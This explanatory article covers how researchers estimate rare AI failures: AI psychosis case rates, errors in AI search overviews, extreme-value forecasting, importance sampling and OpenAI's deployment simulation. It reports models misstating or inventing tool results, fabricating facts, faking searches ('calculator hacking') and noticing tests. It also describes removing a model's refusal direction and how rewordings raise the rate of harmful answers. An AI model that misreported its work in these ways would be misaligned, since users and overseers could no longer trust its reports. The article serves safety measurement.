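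Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when the text showed signs that users had acted against their values, but users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. A company that relied on thumbs-up ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore miss many of the worst, and might even train its models to produce more of them. An experiment in the same paper was mildly reassuring about training. On 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, choosing the replies favoured by one of Anthropic's preference models (a model that scores answers during training) did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

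### AI psychosis in patient records

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychotic symptoms, especially delusions, that begin or get worse while someone is using a chatbot. It is not an established diagnosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes.

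They found 73 patients. In 17 cases the AI use was harmless, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The other 28 had used a chatbot in a way that appeared to make their psychosis worse. That last group was 0.013% of all the patients, or about 1 in 7,700.

This rate is a share of all 215,712 patients who received mental health care, although the paper describes it as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those patients would be 0.26%, 20 times higher. Bergson and colleagues also write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which measure different things. The estimate is close to OpenAI's 0.01% only by coincidence, because it is a share of patients over more than three years and the 0.01% is a share of messages. OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users includes people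 whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

The true number of cases at Vanderbilt is probably higher than 28, because doctors do not routinely ask patients about chatbots or record the answers. The study also can't give a rate per chatbot user. If a fifth of the patients used chatbots, the 28 cases would be 0.065% of those users.

The reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three, or about 1 patient in 72,000. The median age was 27.5, and 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. People may be most easily influenced early in the illness, though younger patients may also use chatbots more. The notes for 24 of the cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind the 2025 sycophancy episode. But chatbot use was growing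 quickly over the same period, and doctors were more likely to ask about it once AI psychosis was in the news.

Researchers searched the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric records from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for their mental illness, most commonly delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

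The psychiatric service saw 53,974 patients in the period, so the 38 patients are about 1 in 1,400. Of the 38, 11 had delusions, or about 1 in 4,900 of all patients seen, which is the figure to compare with Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, writes that the notes came from 1.5 million people, which would make the overall rate about 1 in 39,000, but 1.5 million is roughly the population of the region. The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their illness or relieve loneliness.

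Neither study had a comparison group, so neither can establish that the chatbot caused anything. A researcher quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Heavy chatbot use might worsen psychosis, but psychosis may also lead someone to stay up all night talking to a chatbot. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* likewise concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms, such as flattering replies that reinforce a delusion, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

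Reading more transcripts would not settle the question. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write nearly the same words in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They want consenting patients to donate their chat logs so that researchers can link the logs to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have started a study that links chat logs to patients. To separate cause from coincidence, such studies would also need similar patients who used chatbots less, or a trial that changes how the chatbot behaves.

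### Wrong answers in search and health

The New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above many search results. Oumi entered 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, a test set created by OpenAI, and used another AI model to judge the answers. AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model.

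This counts model errors. Wrong answers are so common that false alarms matter much less here than with psychosis. If the judge rejected one in every 1,000 correct answers, about 99% of the answers it rejected would still be wrong. The sampling error is below one percentage point.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and the newspaper's article, reprinted as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, puts the errors at tens of millions an hour. A 9 percent error rate across 5 trillion searches would produce 450 billion errors a year, or 51 million an hour, so the article evidently assumed that every search produces an overview. Many do not, as The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, uses the same two numbers but gets 225 billion errors a year, which would be right if half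 of all searches had an overview.

The error rate is even less certain than the volume. Oumi itself describes the SimpleQA questions as challenging, and a Google spokesperson objected that they don't reflect what people search for. Someone who types the name of their bank to find its website is unlikely to get a false answer. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed volume and error rate. Its shares of searches with an overview and its 1% error rate are made up.

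| Searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong overviews a year | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 20% | 9% | 90 billion | 10 million |
| 20% | 1% | 10 billion | 1.1 million |

"Millions of errors an hour" survives even the most cautious row, but only just, and the estimates differ by a factor of 45.

An older test shows how strongly the choice of questions affects the error rate. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the Tow Center at Columbia University had given eight AI search products excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The products got more than 60% wrong overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but even then, multiplying 60% by the world's searches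 would not have given a sound estimate of total errors, because hardly anyone uses a search engine to identify articles from excerpts.

A wrong answer also does not necessarily cause harm. In one error reported in the New York Times article, an overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. If one wrong overview in a million led to an injury, 225 billion wrong overviews a year would lead to 225,000 injuries. If one in a billion did, they would lead to 225. No measurement shows which rate is closer to the truth. The Decoder notes that the test did not check whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes, so the net effect is unknown.

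The evidence on health answers is much thinner. Reiter describes a study in which 100 patients talked to a medical chatbot a few days before an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors could stop a conversation if they saw a risk of harm or distress, but never did. In three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected something minor the chatbot had made up. Three in 100 would be 30,000 in a million consultations, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. This figure also counts doctors' interventions, so it doesn't measure how often people are harmed when they ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home, unsupervised.

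### Harmful actions by agents

No public source seems to give both the rate of harmful actions by AI agents in ordinary use and the number of runs reviewed. Reports of single incidents aren't enough to calculate that rate. Suppose a company announces that its agents have deleted the wrong files ten times. If it found those cases by checking 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, the rate is about 1 in 1,000. If it ran 100 million tasks and learned of the ten cases from complaints, we know only that the rate is at least 1 in 10 million. At 35 million tasks a day, the first rate would mean 35,000 deletions a day, and the second would mean at least three or four.

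## How can a developer estimate a failure rate too low to appear in tests?

The rates in the previous section come mostly from systems that people already use. Before release, a developer has only test results, which usually show no instances of a rare failure. A result of zero still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is usually far too high to be reassuring. Newer methods get more information from the same number of tests by measuring how close a model comes to failing, or by deliberately making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that.

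### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p per use, and n independent tests produce no failures. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

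| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. A developer can't use ten thousand clean tests to distinguish a model that fails once in a million uses from one that never fails. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential warning in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. Medical researchers use the same rule for trials that find no side effects.

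*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public safety benchmarks, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

These benchmarks measure a failure rate per harmful request, so a developer should multiply it by the number of harmful requests, not by all uses. Zero failures in 2,100 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.14%. If one use in 10,000 is a harmful request, a billion daily uses contain 100,000 of them, and the bound allows about 140 failures a day, compared with 1.4 million if it were applied to every use.

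The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that every failure is noticed. If a developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and failure depends entirely on the prompt, the runs count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. If the judge catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a claim of "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

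With enough money, a developer could run more tests. Showing that the imaginary chatbot's failure rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million interactions without a failure. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, people would have to read 3,000 false alarms. The developer would have to repeat all this for every new version.

### Measuring near misses

Most tests take one answer per query and mark it safe or harmful. A single answer doesn't show how likely a query is to produce harm, because a language model picks its words partly at random, and the same query can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a fixed query shows a specified behaviour.

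In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. They compared a single answer, built from the model's most probable words, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
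| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge rated the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of the requests at least one flag. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, since only 17.9% of the requests had any flag, but some of the increase could still be false alarms.

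Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast three measures of failure after release. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. Here are all three for two made-up sets of 10,000 queries.

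| | One query fails half the time, the rest never | Every query fails once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 30%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 63% |

A developer who looked only for bad queries would find nothing to fix in the second set, although it is slightly more likely to produce a failure.

The forecast works like this:

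1. Collect a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is −3.3 when p is one in a trillion, −2.6 when it is one in a million, −1.5 at 1% and 0.4 at 50%. This puts extremely small probabilities and fairly large ones on one manageable scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 should reach the highest score, two in 1,000 the second highest, and so on.
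4. Let S be the share of queries above a given score. Fit a straight line to the ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score Q that only one query in n exceeds.

At that score S is 1/n, so the last step is a short piece of algebra:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the same formula. Converting the score Q back to a probability then gives the forecast of the worst-query risk, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

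The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, in which the share of values above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises. An exponential decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They expect this pattern by analogy with how models improve during training. The analogy is suggestive but not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

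Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line with a = −4.605 and b = −16.118. Every tenfold increase in n then raises the score by 0.5.

| Number of queries (n) | Score of the worst query (Q) | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 million | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 69% |

If one line described all the queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 6.2 in a million. At a billion queries a day, that would mean about 6,200 expected failures. A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have less than a 1% chance of catching a failure. If it caught none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 million failures a day. The method therefore gives an estimate instead of a very loose upper bound, but the estimate depends on the line staying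 straight far beyond the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make forecasts, then compared these with results from a much larger set. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular answer or keyword, which they could calculate without sampling. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

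| | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 50, and an error of 2.4 means it was wrong by a factor of 250. The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, which is close enough to be useful. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average, too far off to help.

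Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, and Anthropic's summary uses this number. It applies only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, whereas the 72% covers a range of test sizes, including 100 queries. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7, or a factor of five.

The method did better on tests closer to real use. For some topics, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. They kept only the topics on which none of 100 initial queries produced such an answer at least half the time, because a developer would want a forecast in those cases. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but these forecasts went up to only 10,000 queries, compared with 90,000 in the main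 experiments. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecast probability differed from the actual probability by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

All the deployments in these experiments were simulated, with at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, which covers twice as many powers of ten as their longest forecasts, so the error from a small bend in the line would have twice as far to grow.

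### Why the forecast is usually too high, and sometimes far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the forecast's errors come from. One source is chance in which queries end up in the test. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. The true share varies from test to test, and on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, it averages about 1 in 1,780, so the top score is typically rarer than the method assumes. This makes scores seem to rise faster with n than they do, and the forecast tends to be too high.

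This bias is the same for every model, apart from a scaling factor. It is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* calls over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction", since a developer who expects too many failures will be too careful. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the details of the fit. They show that estimating the ranks differently would remove the average bias, but not the random scatter.

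The line may also bend, making the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, or too low if they become rare more slowly.

The most dangerous error happens when the test misses a whole category of risky queries. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual format that defeats the model's safeguards half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, but a billion queries would contain about 10,000 and produce about 5,000 failures. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because the ten highest scores in the test come from ordinary queries and carry no information about the unusual format.

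Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. They designed the game so that a forecast based on the test would be too low, and it was.

Their more worrying result uses real messages that people sent to chatbots. They took messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a test of 250 messages gave a forecast for a set of only 2,050 messages that was about 60 times too low.

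This result and Jones and colleagues' may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. For each topic, Jones and colleagues' queries came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than messages from thousands of strangers. The evidence from real messages seems more relevant to a public chatbot, so a developer should not assume that the forecast will overestimate the risk.

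Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large collection of queries into a small test and a large pretend deployment, then train the model so that its results in the test predict its results in the deployment. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks also became far less likely. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest models. Training a model on a risk measure can teach it to fail in ways that the measure misses. The researchers checked for this by looking for passwords later in the replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model leaked it in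 none.

### Making harmful answers common on purpose

If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, measuring that rate directly takes tens of thousands of samples. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weighting each one to correct for the difference between the two models.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and U(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. The original model's chance of giving a harmful answer is the sum of P(x) over all harmful answers. Since P(x) = U(x) × P(x)/U(x), this sum equals the average of the weight P(x)/U(x) over answers from the unsafe version, with harmless answers counting as zero.

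For example, suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each of its harmful answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing that by 500 gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

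Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it writes. They compare the average signals for harmful and harmless requests to find the direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it. Removing too much makes the harmful answers very different from the original model's, and the weights used in the estimate become erratic. So they mix the unsafe version's word choices with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few words, and search for the settings that give the most stable estimate.

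The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts. But the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which can't confirm a rate much below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report estimates as low as five in a trillion, which nobody could realistically verify by sampling.

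They then used the method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. Another AI model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such contrasts, but the effect also appeared in fresh samples. In 100 tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

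A test that uses one wording per request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the average failure rate. If only one of those 25 wordings were dangerous, and people used all of them equally often, the average rate for the request about prejudice would be 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

Developers can also use estimates for many wordings to forecast the risk of new queries. Angell and colleagues measured the risk of 30% of the rewordings and used the results to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The researchers appear to have split the rewordings individually at random, so nearly every request in the second group would also have had a version in the first.

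Importance sampling works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original model. If half of the original's harmful answers are in prose and half in verse, and the unsafe version almost never writes verse, a typical estimate will be half the true rate. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by drawing a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to get genuine examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. It then compared these with the output of various imitations. The behaviours were simple, such as swearing or using a Chinese character.

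None of the methods the researchers tested imitated the model's real lapses closely while using little compute. In one example, steering produced gibberish containing swear words, whereas the model's real lapses were fluent sentences with a swear word in them. Training on genuine examples gave better imitations, but it needed about a million runs of the model to catch up with the methods that used less compute, and most of those runs went to finding the rare examples. The less faithful imitations also gave less accurate estimates of the rate. Letting the original model finish the answer helped every method they combined it with, which supports that part of Angell and colleagues' design.

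Importance sampling can also concentrate on risky questions instead of risky answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to find the inputs on which models are most likely to be wrong. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4. One model failed on 0.0254% of questions, which would be 254,000 wrong answers in a billion.

### Mixing a safe model with an unsafe one

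A related method, logit path extrapolation, uses the whole range between a model and its unsafe version. At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The method combines the logits of the two models:

mixed logit = α × original + (1 − α) × unsafe

At α = 0 the mixture is the unsafe version, and at α = 1 it is the original model. In between, harmful answers are rarer than in the unsafe version but still common enough to count. When the mixture gives harmful answers less than half the time, the logarithm of their rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. The tester measures the rate at several mixtures and extends the line to α = 1. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. Extending the line gives a rate of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for the original model, and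 the measurements need only a few thousand samples.

In a 2026 test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and also beat importance sampling. But the test compared how well the methods separated harmful requests the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. A method could do this well and still get the rates wrong by a constant factor, so the result does not show that the estimated rates are accurate.

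The straight line has only been observed, not proven to hold in general, so it could fail without warning. Suppose the original model's rare failures take the form of fictional stories, while the unsafe version answers directly. Adding more of the unsafe version will make direct answers common but leave the stories as rare as before, so the line will predict the rate of direct answers but not the rate of stories.

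Developers can use methods that need access to a model's internals on their own models, but outsiders can use them only on open ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It sends the model a batch of prompts, keeps the fraction that got the worst responses, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth four times, and 30% of the final batch reaches the level being looked for, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. With as few as 200 prompts, the method could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write absurdly long answers. It needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, as length does, so that it can tell which prompts bring the model closer to failure. It can't do that when the model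 either deletes the wrong folder or doesn't.

For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models, with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that caused the event often found none and estimated the rate as exactly zero. Another method never returned zero but tended to overestimate. Which method did best depended on how serious underestimating was relative to overestimating. A developer checking for catastrophic failures could reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but one deciding which of 500 minor faults to fix first would be better off with the less biased method.

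### When real queries differ from the test

These methods and the rule of three can describe what will happen after release only if the test queries resemble the real ones. Importance sampling can measure the risk of a particular query very precisely, but the number of failures still depends on how many people send that query and how they word it.

Eshra and colleagues used random numbers to generate strings of tokens as prompts, rather than using messages people had sent. They say that their probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The results also varied considerably with the method of generating prompts. The probabilities can still help compare two models on the same prompts, but multiplying them by a billion uses would not give a meaningful estimate of the number of failures.

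Even a tiny difference between test queries and real ones can matter. Suppose the two sets are identical except that one real query in a million belongs to a type missing from the test, and the model fails on half of those. At a billion queries a day, this adds 500 failures a day, yet no practical comparison of the two sets would find the difference. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that however similar two sources of queries are by standard statistical measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart once the number of queries is large enough. When they made forecasts from only the mildest attacks in their password game and tested those forecasts on the other kinds of attack, the squared error more than quadrupled.

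Jones and colleagues did not study such differences, but they suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. That should work reasonably well for failures users run into by accident, as long as people keep using the model in much the same way. It protects much less well against attackers, who change their queries when the old ones stop working.

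## Can past conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

In 2026, OpenAI published a large-scale method called deployment simulation, which replays past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counts the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the rates OpenAI measured after release. But assuming that the rates would not change worked about as well.

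### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
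4. Have another AI model grade the replies for known kinds, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers simulated each new release using conversations with the previous one, which gave three sets of forecasts. Each set covered 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search.

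Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, and noticing could change how it behaves. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

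Extremism accounts for much of the gap. None of the four models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer three times. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the prompts score seven. The simulation's success on extremism also rests on very few cases. Its forecast of an increase with GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, seems to have come from finding two cases instead of one.

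OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across all 60 forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A forecast can do about this well without simulation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

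The researchers' main statistical test also showed no advantage for the simulation over repeating the old rates (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time. Here are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
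|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Saying in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they actually became more common. The test gives most weight to common behaviours, so these two results nearly cancelled out.

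Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser to do a calculation but acts as if it had searched for something. It was 21 times as common as forecast. In a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody can select them before release, when a developer sees only the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's rate by at least 1.5 times, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted an improvement but the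 model got worse, so a developer who relied on those forecasts would have been falsely reassured.

Some of the published GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the release. The team registered its first set on March 6, 2026, and those did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts before any of them had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the data for the comparison methods. The final result against the challenging prompts was p = 0.047, but they don't treat it as confirmation because of those late corrections.

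All these rates depend on an AI grader's judgments. The same grader judges replies before and after release, so a type of harm it always overlooks will not show up as a forecasting error. False alarms could also inflate the rates. The grader found unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, equivalent to 37,000 in a billion. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 100,000, more than a quarter of those cases would be false.

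### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in misbehavior rates between the replay and real use, apart from chance, had to come from the environment. They then isolated the effect of the older conversations by comparing this replay with the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

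The two errors multiply:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay rate) × (replay rate / forecast)

Suppose the actual rate is 30 per 100,000, the replay gives 10, and the forecast is 15. The environment made the estimate three times too low, while the older conversations made it 1.5 times too high. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is wrong only by a factor of two.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict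 what people will type.

A forecast from last month's conversations could still be out of date by the time the model comes out. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Part of that weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions. The researchers now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

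### Use in later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental" and forecasts that 56 in every 100,000 replies might violate OpenAI's harassment policy. This rate is for the model alone, before other safeguards block some bad replies.

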